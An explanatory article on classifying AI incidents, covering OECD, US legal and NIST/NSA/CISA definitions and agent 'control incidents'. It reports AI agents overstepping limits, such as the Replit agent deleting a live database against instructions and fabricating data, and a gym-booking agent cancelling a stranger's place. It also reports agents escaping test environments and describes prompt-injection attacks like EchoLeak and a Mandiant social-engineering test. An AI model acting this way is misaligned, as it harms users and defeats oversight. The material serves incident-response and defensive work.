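# Classifying AI incidents: taxonomies, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue and its additions for AI agents

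## What counts as an AI incident, and why organisations record them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to actual harm. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, gives three early cases in *When AI Systems Fail*: a trading algorithm that caused a market "flash crash" in 2010, an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person in 2019. These incidents have very little in common and need different fixes, so companies, regulators and researchers sort incidents into kinds. Some sort by the harm people suffered, and others by the fault behind it. When somebody attacked the system, they can also sort by the method of attack, using MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE.

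*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Most proposed definitions differ over whether someone has to have been hurt.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

The definitions that many others now build on come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

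- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the way critical infrastructure is managed and run
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The list is broader than it first appears. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation under property. Misuse counts as use, and a developer can cause an incident before releasing anything, for instance by breaching copyright when training a model.

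The definition of an AI hazard is worded like that of an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. The definition sets no threshold for "plausibly", so two careful people can disagree about whether the same system is a hazard.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards in the OECD's terminology, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, counts them as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the database's Incident 8, in which Uber's autonomous cars ran red lights.

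In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw or weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of "attack" from ISO/IEC 27000:2018, an international standard for information security, which covers any attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. A failed attempt therefore counts as an attack, even if it harms nobody.

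For example, suppose a furniture retailer builds a customer-service chatbot and connects it to its order records. The chatbot's instructions tell it to show an order only to the customer who placed it. Nothing else enforces this rule, and the language model sometimes breaks it when a user insists. As long as the chatbot runs only on a test server with made-up customers, this flaw is only a vulnerability.

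On launch day the chatbot starts using real customer records. The fault is the same as before, but anyone who argues with the chatbot could now get strangers' home addresses, so the company has a hazard. In the second week a customer mistypes an order number and insists that the order is his, but the connection drops just before another household's address appears. This is a near miss, which still counts as a hazard. In the third week the address does appear, and the company has an incident because it has breached somebody's privacy.

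None of this involved an attacker. If someone had deliberately tried to collect addresses, that would have been an attack, but it would have been an incident only if it succeeded. Real cases are seldom this orderly, and a company may learn of the vulnerability, the hazard and the incident at the same time, from a single customer complaint.

### What makes a system an agent

The retailer's chatbot answers questions and a person decides what to do with each answer, but an AI agent can take actions itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on its own to pursue a goal. (The guidance uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the present US administration's term for AI.) Such a system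 typically consists of a generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools to act with.

Suppose the retailer now replaces its chatbot with an agent that settles complaints. The work runs roughly as follows.

1. An employee or a program gives the agent a goal, such as settling a complaint about a broken table, without listing the steps.
2. The model chooses an action, for example looking up the order. The scaffolding carries it out with a tool and passes the result back to the model.
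3. The model reads the result and chooses the next action. It might write to the warehouse, then check the refund policy, then pay. The loop continues until the model treats the goal as reached or something stops it.
4. Along the way the agent may store notes in a memory, so that a sentence it read on Monday can affect a payment on Friday.
5. It does all this with credentials that the company has delegated to it. The payment system sees an authorised account and has no reason to object.

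An investigator examining a single model response may need only one input and one output. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent's failure unfolds across a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and exchanges with its surroundings. They concede that none of these features is strictly unique to agents. The difference is one of degree, but it is large because an agent can change connected systems before anyone reads its output.

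Agents are also more exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A complaint letter to the retailer might contain text that staff never notice and that tells the agent to approve a refund. The attacker needs no access to the agent beyond a way to put text in front of it. Prompt injection happens while the finished system is running, unlike classical data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from.

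### What a classification is for

The most immediate use is getting the event to the right people. Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two categories in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first covers attacks on an AI system, such as prompt injection or model theft, and the second covers harm caused by the system's misuse or malfunction, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. NIST planned a separate workstream for each. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, by November the agency was considering dividing its main incident-response guide the same way, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

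Incidents caused by the same weakness can still go to different teams, though. If a thief gets the retailer's chatbot to reveal a hundred addresses, the security team has to trace the intruder. There is no intruder if the chatbot shows one address to an honest customer, so that incident goes to the engineers and whoever handles privacy.

A second use is finding earlier cases. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, imagines a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. Searching the AI Incident Database for "translate" returned 40 reports at the time. Some of them concerned a man whom police arrested after his post "good morning" was translated as "attack them". Free-text search finds a report only if the reporter used the word the searcher types. Labels are meant to solve this problem, but labelling lags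 behind collecting. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database, it held over 750 incidents, and its two most prominent classification schemes covered 214 and 188 of them.

Earlier cases also help in choosing a fix. McGregor's risk officer learns that in 2021 no technical measure could reliably prevent such mistranslations, but that a clear notice saying "machine translation" reduces the risk. An engineer of self-driving cars can learn to include pictures of people in safety tests from the case of a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking because a camera had picked up her portrait on the side of a bus. The retailer learns that a written instruction was the only barrier. Rewording it may help a little, but an identity check inside the order system would work however the model behaved.

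Finally, a label can trigger a legal deadline for reporting an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines: 2 days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 if somebody has died and 15 in every other case. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, although amendments have delayed the Act's underlying requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most capable models, allows 15 days for reporting a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape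 monitoring, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The EU definition requires harm to have occurred, so the same event could be reportable in California but not in the EU. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers 29 shared criteria for reporting across borders.

### Where the shared records came from

Aviation has kept such records the longest. The US National Transportation Safety Board's database covers civil accidents and selected incidents since 1962, according to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), and the Aviation Safety Network's records of airliner accidents go back to 1919. NASA also runs a reporting system, which *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes as a collection of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and crew. It can include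 problems that didn't cause a crash, but it cannot show how often problems occur because it holds only what people choose to report.

Aviation uses the word "incident" differently from the OECD. In McGregor's example, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, because it raised the risk of an accident, and an accident if it burns them. He credits shared records with part of the industry's safety gains, citing an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That fall also reflects other improvements over those fifty years, such as better training and safety equipment, so it doesn't show how much the records contributed.

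Computer security instead catalogues weaknesses. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which MITRE runs, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier so that software vendors, customers and researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw. It held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. An entry records a vulnerability whether or not it has harmed anyone.

AI had neither kind of record, only lists of failures that a few individuals kept in Google documents and on GitHub, which readers had to page through link by link. The Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database to the public in November 2020, according to the database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*. The idea of a searchable archive of events came from aviation, and the numbered identifiers from CVE. One identifier can cover many reports. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing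 737 MAX, had 18 in McGregor's account, partly because people disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame and he wanted the archive to keep the disagreement.

Air accident records rest on flight data and an expert inquiry. The AI Incident Database has no equivalent investigators, and it began with articles from the popular, trade and academic press. Its records can show that something went wrong and who says so, but they give much weaker evidence of why it happened.

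### Four questions about one event

A complaint letter with hidden text could get the retailer's agent to refund 300 euros for a sofa the sender never bought. This event can be classified by its harm, cause, attack technique or severity. The harm is a financial loss, which the OECD counts as harm to property. The cause is that the model treated text it was reading as an instruction, and the payment tool issued the refund without a person's approval. The attack technique is prompt injection. The severity is minor, but it would rise if a few thousand other people copied the letter.

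These answers vary independently. If the agent had misread an honest complaint and paid out the same 300 euros, the harm and severity would be unchanged, but there would be no attack technique to record. Sidhu and colleagues similarly distinguish schemes that classify why an incident happened from schemes that classify how it affected people. They see no need to merge the two, since a database can use several schemes at once. They are more concerned about conflicting legal definitions, because a legal definition determines who has which duties to whom.

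Severity is the least settled of the four. Perset and Aranda add a "serious AI incident", such as one that kills somebody, and an "AI disaster", which disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, and note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations that train or test highly capable agents to set their severity scores before an incident happens, but the same guidance lists severity scores as an area for future work.

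## How an AI incident differs from a conventional security event

Most large organisations have a security team whose incident procedure assumes that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the organisation's systems and that the organisation is the victim. The team disconnects the affected machines, locks the attacker out and installs a patch that stops the same attack from working again.

The current edition of NIST's main incident-response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), gives seven examples of incidents, all of which involve an attacker. They include ransomware, phishing and a flood of traffic that knocks a service offline.

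Reporting forms follow the same pattern. CISA revised its online form in November 2026, and according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), it now has questions on malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. Some of its terms come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Consistent terms help CISA recognise when attacks on different organisations are part of one campaign. But if the furniture retailer's agent misread an honest complaint and refunded 300 euros, whoever filled in the form would struggle to find a box for that. "Insider threat" comes closest, because the agent holds company credentials, but nobody inside the company meant any harm.

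### The legal definitions

NIST's guide takes its definition from a 2014 federal law on information security. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2), an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two conditions:

- it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," information or an information system, by threatening its confidentiality, integrity or availability
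- it violates the law or a policy or procedure on security or acceptable use, or imminently threatens to.

Confidentiality fails when the retailer's chatbot shows a stranger's address, integrity fails when someone alters an order without permission, and availability fails when the order system goes down. Neither condition in the definition mentions an attacker, though the phrase "without lawful authority" fits an attacker best.

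In its playbook, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with private companies, adapts the definition of an incident to AI. Raunak and Cihon adopt this version as a working definition for attacks on AI. It keeps the wording about jeopardy, which also appears in the U.S. Code (2024) provisions that govern CISA, and applies it to the AI system, "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system" and information stored on any of them.

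The playbook's definition omits the statute's condition about policies. An employee who plans a holiday with the company's agent may break an acceptable-use policy, which would make this an incident under the statute but not under the playbook, because nothing is in jeopardy. Harm to people is a more serious gap. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, every system and record may remain intact. The playbook's definition then doesn't cover the case, and the statute covers it only if somebody broke a law or a policy.

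### Attackers, victims and the part the AI plays

An AI incident may have no attacker. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate. Officials then fined an unrelated person. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists deliberate causes of AI incidents, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, including discrimination, user error and data drift (when live data stops resembling the data a model learned from).

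Conventional software also fails without an attacker. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* recounts how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, banks and retailers around the world, and how the company emphasised that this was not a cyberattack. Organisations often leave such failures to their IT operations staff, and Nelson and colleagues exclude power failures and natural disasters from their guide. With AI, it is harder to tell at the start whether there was an attacker. When the retailer's agent pays a refund it shouldn't have, the payment record looks the same whether the agent misread an honest letter or followed instructions hidden in a dishonest one.

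The person harmed may also have no connection with the operator. Conventional breaches hurt outsiders too, typically customers whose data the attacker stole, but only through a compromise of the operator's system. Nobody had compromised the British camera. It ran as usual while the wrong person got the fine, so a security team watching for intruders would have seen nothing. In such cases, the operator may learn of the incident only when the victim complains.

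The AI itself can be the target of an attack, the instrument that somebody uses against others, or the source of the harm. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) similarly divides incidents into attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and AI that breaks. Raunak and Cihon use only two roles, with the AI as the "object" in attacks and the "subject" in a single category of misuse and malfunction. NIST, NSA and CISA add the term "control incident" for when an agent is the source of the harm because it took significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the same event can also be a cybersecurity incident, for instance if the agent breaks into another company's system.

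Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, further distinguishes the ways AI can be used as an instrument. An attacker can use AI to deceive, for example by having it write better phishing emails, or as a "force-multiplier" that runs a whole campaign. Defenders can also use it in both ways, as a decoy or to detect intrusions. Nelson notes that deception falls outside the playbook's definition because the AI isn't what the attacker puts in jeopardy.

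An attack that uses AI as the instrument may look entirely conventional to the victim. In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group disclosed what it called the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. A company that runs the tool may not use any AI itself, and it needs a patch just as it would if a person had written the exploit.

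### Evidence, repair and containment

Investigators of a conventional attack can often repeat it on an unpatched copy of the software. An AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so the retailer's engineers could give the same agent the same letter ten times and see it refuse the refund every time. Participants in NIST's workshop raised this difficulty, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. They also said that the model's provider, a cloud company or a reseller may hold the technical records, and they wanted contracts that require these companies to hand over evidence. Japan's AI Safety Institute adds that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or with abnormal behaviour that operators cannot control. Investigators can ask the agent why it acted, but its answer is also generated text and needs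 checking.

Repair is harder because there may be no single bug to fix. The *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, explains that attackers can extract information by changing the meaning of an input instead of exploiting flawed code. A model is useful because it follows written instructions, so engineers cannot simply remove that behavior. They can close particular routes that attackers use to get text in or data out.

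In February 2024 somebody discovered an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. The attack started with a prompt injection in a phishing email and ended with private data concealed in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). About six months later the security researchers Aim Labs reported another attack on Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He traces these attacks to a combination of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft, but an email assistant needs access to private data to be useful.

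Responders usually contain an intruder by cutting off the machine the intruder controls, but an agent can have access to many connected services. The workshop's participants said that isolating one host may therefore not be enough, and called for more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on what the agent has permission to do.

In a test, staff from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it access to their outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the assistant copied sensitive code to that account. Disconnecting the assistant's server afterwards would not have brought the code back. Automated attacks and agent failures may also unfold faster than people can react, according to a warning from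 the workshop reported by MeriTalk.

None of these six differences is unique to AI. Some ordinary bugs are hard to reproduce, and a thief with stolen cloud credentials can also move between services. But a single AI incident can combine several of these differences, and the usual steps of isolating, patching and closing the case then leave much of the work undone.

### Whether safety and security incidents need different records

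The OECD post argues that records should reflect the difference between safety and security. It treats security as a part of safety made harder by people who want to cause harm. Defenders need to know how easily an attacker could repeat the event, how many others know the method, and which other products share the weak component. The OECD's common reporting framework doesn't cover these matters.

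The post illustrates this with a facial recognition system. If the system fails to recognise people with certain features as human, the record should describe whom this harms and how. People might also alter their features to become invisible to a home security camera that uses the same system. The camera's owner then needs to know how hard the trick is and how widely it has spread.

Secrecy is another reason to treat AI incidents and security events separately. Publishing a vulnerability helps defenders and does little harm if attackers already know about it. But if hardly anyone knows about it, security teams prefer to keep it quiet until the vendor has a fix. They couldn't do that if a public record described every incident in full.

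Requiring security questions for every incident would also do harm. Someone reporting a discriminatory decision or an injury by a robot has no attack to document, and pages of questions about one would obscure the important details. The post therefore proposes either extra fields that apply only to security incidents or a flag that sends these incidents into a parallel process. Both would need a clear way to reclassify an event from safety to security, because it is often uncertain at first whether an incident has exposed a vulnerability.

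US law does not support the argument's starting premise that all security incidents are harm events, though not all harm events are security incidents. Under US law, an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" a system is an incident before any damage has happened, and even actual jeopardy means only danger. In one of the seven examples from Nelson and colleagues, an attacker obtains administrator credentials at a software provider and so puts its customers' data at risk. This counts as an incident even if nobody has read the data.

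Other provisions of the U.S. Code confirm that an event can be an incident without causing harm. For mandatory reporting by critical infrastructure, the Code excludes occurrences that imminently but not actually jeopardise a system. This exclusion would be unnecessary if the ordinary definition already required damage. The provisions on a "significant incident" add a test of "demonstrable harm" to national interests or to the public, but likely harm is enough to meet it.

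Some events are best accepted as security incidents in US law and only hazards in the OECD's terms. This is simpler than counting the cost of an investigation and password resets as harm, which would make almost every false alarm a harm event and defeat the purpose of the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards.

The case for separate fields holds without the premise, and is arguably stronger. If an attacker got in and did nothing, there is little to enter on a form built around harm, although defenders could learn a great deal from the event. Adding fields also seems safer than creating a fully separate process. The retailer may not know for a week whether it is dealing with a thief. Investigators can add fields to a single record as they learn more, whereas a report that has to move between two systems can get lost.

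The two communities also define AI security incidents differently. In the OECD post, an AI security incident is one that an attacker caused intentionally. For Raunak and Cihon, it is one in which somebody compromised the security properties of the AI. If a government's hackers use several ordinary accounts with an AI provider to plan cyber operations, they are attackers, but the AI works as designed, so Raunak and Cihon classify this example as misuse. A count of AI security incidents could therefore include or omit the same event, depending on the definition used.

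### Four hard cases

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. If an attacker sent a crafted email to a company that used Copilot, the assistant could follow the instructions in the email and send private data to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, "critical", according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. Microsoft had already fixed it, customers had to do nothing, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

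Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not reached sensitive user data. Microsoft is well placed to know, but it also has an interest in the answer. The title of *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a product in commercial use. But EchoLeak has no documented victim, so it is a hazard in the OECD's terms. Whether it was an incident under the US statute depends on whether a flaw that nobody has abused counts as an "occurrence". The score of 9.3 reflects how bad an attack could have been, not harm that took place.

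In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using a coding agent from Replit and had told it not to change any code. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted a live database anyway and fabricated data to cover up the error.

The agent then replied that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reports. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback did work after all. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and would refund Lemkin, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The machine-written explanation in the OECD entry nevertheless refers to "permanent data loss". Lemkin suffered a temporary loss and considerable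 disruption, which is still enough for an AI incident.

When asked for its reasons, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That explanation was of little use to engineers. Masad responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new code could no longer reach a customer's real data. He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

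There was no attacker, so the OECD post's scheme would place the case under safety. But the deletion damaged the integrity and availability of information, and Lemkin had forbidden it, so it arguably meets the wording of the statutory definition. The case also matters to the security team in practice, because an attacker who got a prompt injection into the same agent might have deleted the same database. Separating the databases protects against deletion with or without an attacker.

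**Face-swapping for fraud.** The OECD post lists as a security incident a case from China in which criminals allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition and commit financial fraud. The face-swapping tool was the means of attack, and the facial recognition system, also an AI system, was the target. Because the target accepted an impostor, the case plausibly fits the playbook's definition.

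If the criminals instead used the same tool on a video call to fool a bank clerk, with the same intent and the same sum stolen, no AI system would be in jeopardy, so the playbook's definition would no longer apply. It would still be a security incident under the OECD post's test of intent. The choice of definition matters a good deal for comparing statistics, but less than one might expect for the response, because the bank needs a better way to check identity in both cases.

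Mandiant also describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop. According to Help Net Security, it made more than 15,000 expensive requests to online services in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions. If the agent was using its normal permissions, a tool that looks for unauthorised access would not have flagged the requests.

The effects resemble those of a flood of requests from an attacker, which Nelson and colleagues list as an incident, but here the company's own agent sent the requests. The loop jeopardized the availability of the company's systems, but it may not have done so "without lawful authority", as the statutory definition requires, because the company had presumably given the agent permission to make such requests. The case is plainly an AI incident under the OECD's definition, since the company lost money. It did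 more documented damage than EchoLeak, but it would never receive a CVE identifier or a CVSS score unless somebody traced the loop to a flaw in a product.

### A procedure for sorting a new event

These distinctions lead to a short procedure that an organisation can follow when an event comes in.

1. Stop the damage. If an agent is still acting, revoke its credentials and halt its pending tasks before discussing what to call the event.
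2. Find out whether anybody suffered harm, including people outside the organisation. If so, it is an AI incident. If harm was only plausible, it is a hazard, and the organisation should still record it.
3. Look for evidence that somebody caused the event on purpose. If the evidence is missing or unclear, security staff should stay on the case until they can rule out an attacker.
4. Establish what part the AI played. Security leads if the AI was the target. If it was only the instrument, the team that handles fraud or abuse may be a better choice. If it was the source, the case goes to the engineers who run it.
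5. Ask whether an attacker could produce the same result deliberately. If so, treat the weakness as a vulnerability, and restrict the technical details until there is a fix.
6. Check the legal definitions one by one, since an event can fall under one reporting duty and outside another.

The third and fifth steps provide the path from safety to security called for in the OECD post. The City of San José's response plan has a sensible default for staff who cannot decide who should handle an event, which is to contact the head of the AI response team, the chief information security officer and the attorney's office.

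| Case | Result | Who leads | Who else needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Hazard, with the AI as target | Microsoft's security team | Customers' security teams |
| Replit deletion | Incident without an attacker, with the AI as source | Replit's engineers | Replit's security team |
| Face-swapping fraud | Security incident, with AI as instrument and target | The victim's fraud and security teams | The supplier of the facial recognition |
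| Accounting agent | Incident without an attacker, with the AI as source | The engineers who run the agent | Finance and security |

### NIST's plan to revise its guide

NIST set out its own plans in Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, in November 2026. It summarises the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. MeriTalk quotes the report's warning that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

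The main proposal is to revise SP 800-61 in two parts. EchoLeak would belong in Part A, which would cover cybersecurity incidents. The Replit deletion and the accounting agent would belong in the possible Part B, on misuse and malfunction. The fraudulent video call is harder to place. At the workshop, Nelson asked what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI, given that SP 800-61r3 does not assume that the defender has AI.

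NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving training data, models, agents and the AI supply chain. It may update its guides to log management (SP 800-92) and sharing threat information (SP 800-150) so that responders have better evidence. According to MeriTalk, the road map sets no deadlines for these documents.

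## Incidents with no attacker: when an AI agent exceeds its task

An AI agent can cause an incident without an attacker by going beyond the task its operator gave it, as the Replit agent did when it deleted a live database. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a separate category for such events, the "SI control incident", in the *Key Practices*, ten voluntary practices for managing incidents while training and evaluating highly capable agents. The guidance followed a summer in which several AI companies said their models had escaped from test environments, according to a CyberScoop report cited in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

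A 2021 In-Q-Tel white paper already listed "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional AI failures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A control incident can be much smaller. One large unauthorised payment could qualify, even if the operator notices within a minute and stops the agent.

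### What the definition covers

According to the definition reported by National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the intended task or to ensure human oversight.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 treats the "SI" in the name as covering the same technologies that federal law defines as AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Even a fairly simple agent could therefore cause a control incident, although the agencies wrote the practices with the most capable agents in mind.

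The definition gives no threshold for "significant". In an earlier CISA exercise on AI incidents, described by SecurityWeek, an incident had to disrupt the AI system's behaviour enough to need intervention. Here "significant" describes the agent's action rather than its effect on the system, and nobody has to have been harmed. An agent that copies its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server may have hurt no one, yet the agencies single out this kind of copying for particular attention. But few operators would open an incident because a coding agent deleted one test it had failed. An organisation could use its severity scores to decide in advance what counts as significant. However, if each laboratory sets its own threshold, two of them could report very different numbers of control incidents for the same behaviour.

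An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This alone would cover most of what agents do, because people use agents so that they don't have to list every step. Nobody tells the furniture retailer's agent to look up a particular order. The rest of the definition narrows it to actions that cross a limit. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one, it is still working towards the goal its operator approved, and its account may have permission to buy.

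Explicit limits include written rules and technical blocks. An implicit limit is one the operator relied on without stating. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see to what they can* describes a software developer in Melbourne who asked his personal agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place, and it could not undo this. The developer had never told it to leave other people's bookings alone, but most people would consider that obvious. It is debatable whether one cancelled gym class counts as "significant".

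Because the category covers implicit limits, an operator can't keep an incident out of it by failing to write any rules. But in hindsight, almost any action that turns out badly can seem to have broken an unstated rule. The agencies reduce this problem by asking operators to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action beforehand.

Some of the limits define the task, and others let people see what the agent is doing and stop it. An agent that switches off its own monitoring has compromised human oversight even if it otherwise does exactly the work it was assigned. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside computer security include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making payments without permission.

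TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes a real case of unauthorised contact. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that the tip went undetected for 72 days. A security team looking for intrusions would have had little reason to notice it.

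### Why an attacker's instructions take an event out of the category

The agencies treat an action that results from a prompt injection as instructed, because the agent followed an instruction, even though it came from an attacker and the operator would have forbidden it. The same reasoning applies to a backdoored model, which an attacker has secretly altered to carry out a plan when a certain trigger appears. Neither event is a control incident, because in a control incident the agent itself departs from its task.

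The retailer could lose the same 300 euros in three ways:

- Hidden text in a complaint letter tells the agent to approve a refund, and it does. This is an AI security incident and not a control incident.
- The agent misreads an honest complaint and pays a refund that it had permission to pay. This is an AI incident, but the agent stayed within its task, so it isn't a control incident either.
- Company policy requires a manager to approve refunds of this size. The agent approves the refund in the manager's place so that it can close the complaint. If the company considers this significant, it is a control incident.

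Separating these incidents from attacks makes sense because an agent that approves a refund without permission needs a different investigation. There is no attacker to trace, and the agent may have understood the complaint correctly. The company has to find out why the agent overrode the approval rule and whether other agents built on the same model would do the same.

### Near misses

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The OECD uses "near miss" for events that come close to harm rather than to a failure of control, so the same event can be both a control incident and an OECD near miss.

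If the retailer's agent tries to approve its own refund and the payment system refuses, the control has held and the event is a control near-miss. If the agent succeeds but an accountant cancels the payment before any money leaves, the control has failed and the event is a control incident, even though the company has lost nothing. If the money leaves, the event is both a control incident and an AI incident. Anyone merging a laboratory's records with those from an OECD-style index needs to keep these meanings separate.

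The boundaries are unclear in conventional security too. *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, describes a typical near miss as a potentially successful attack that is stopped just in time, but finds it unclear which events belong in the category. It proposes four types, sorted partly by whether a person or a system intervened. This distinction is also useful for agents. The operator has some evidence that an automatic block works if it stops an agent, but has mostly been lucky if a stranger happens to notice what the agent is doing.

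### The ten practices

ExecutiveGov reports that the practices build on SP 800-61r3, NIST's incident-response guide, and on NIST's experience running secure tests of frontier models. The agencies group the practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents only the access their task needs, expect them to find misconfigurations, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
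| Detect | 3 and 4 | Define each agent's boundary, monitor both the agent and the machines it runs on, and test the monitors |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve the model and its logs, shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Notify affected parties, meet legal duties, and share information with the government and the public |

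Much of this advice would be familiar to any security team, but some of it addresses the possibility that the agent works against the people watching it. The agencies tell operators to assume that an agent's output might contain an attack on the monitoring software. When investigators use AI models to check the facts of an incident, some of the models should come from a different family, and people should verify the key facts.

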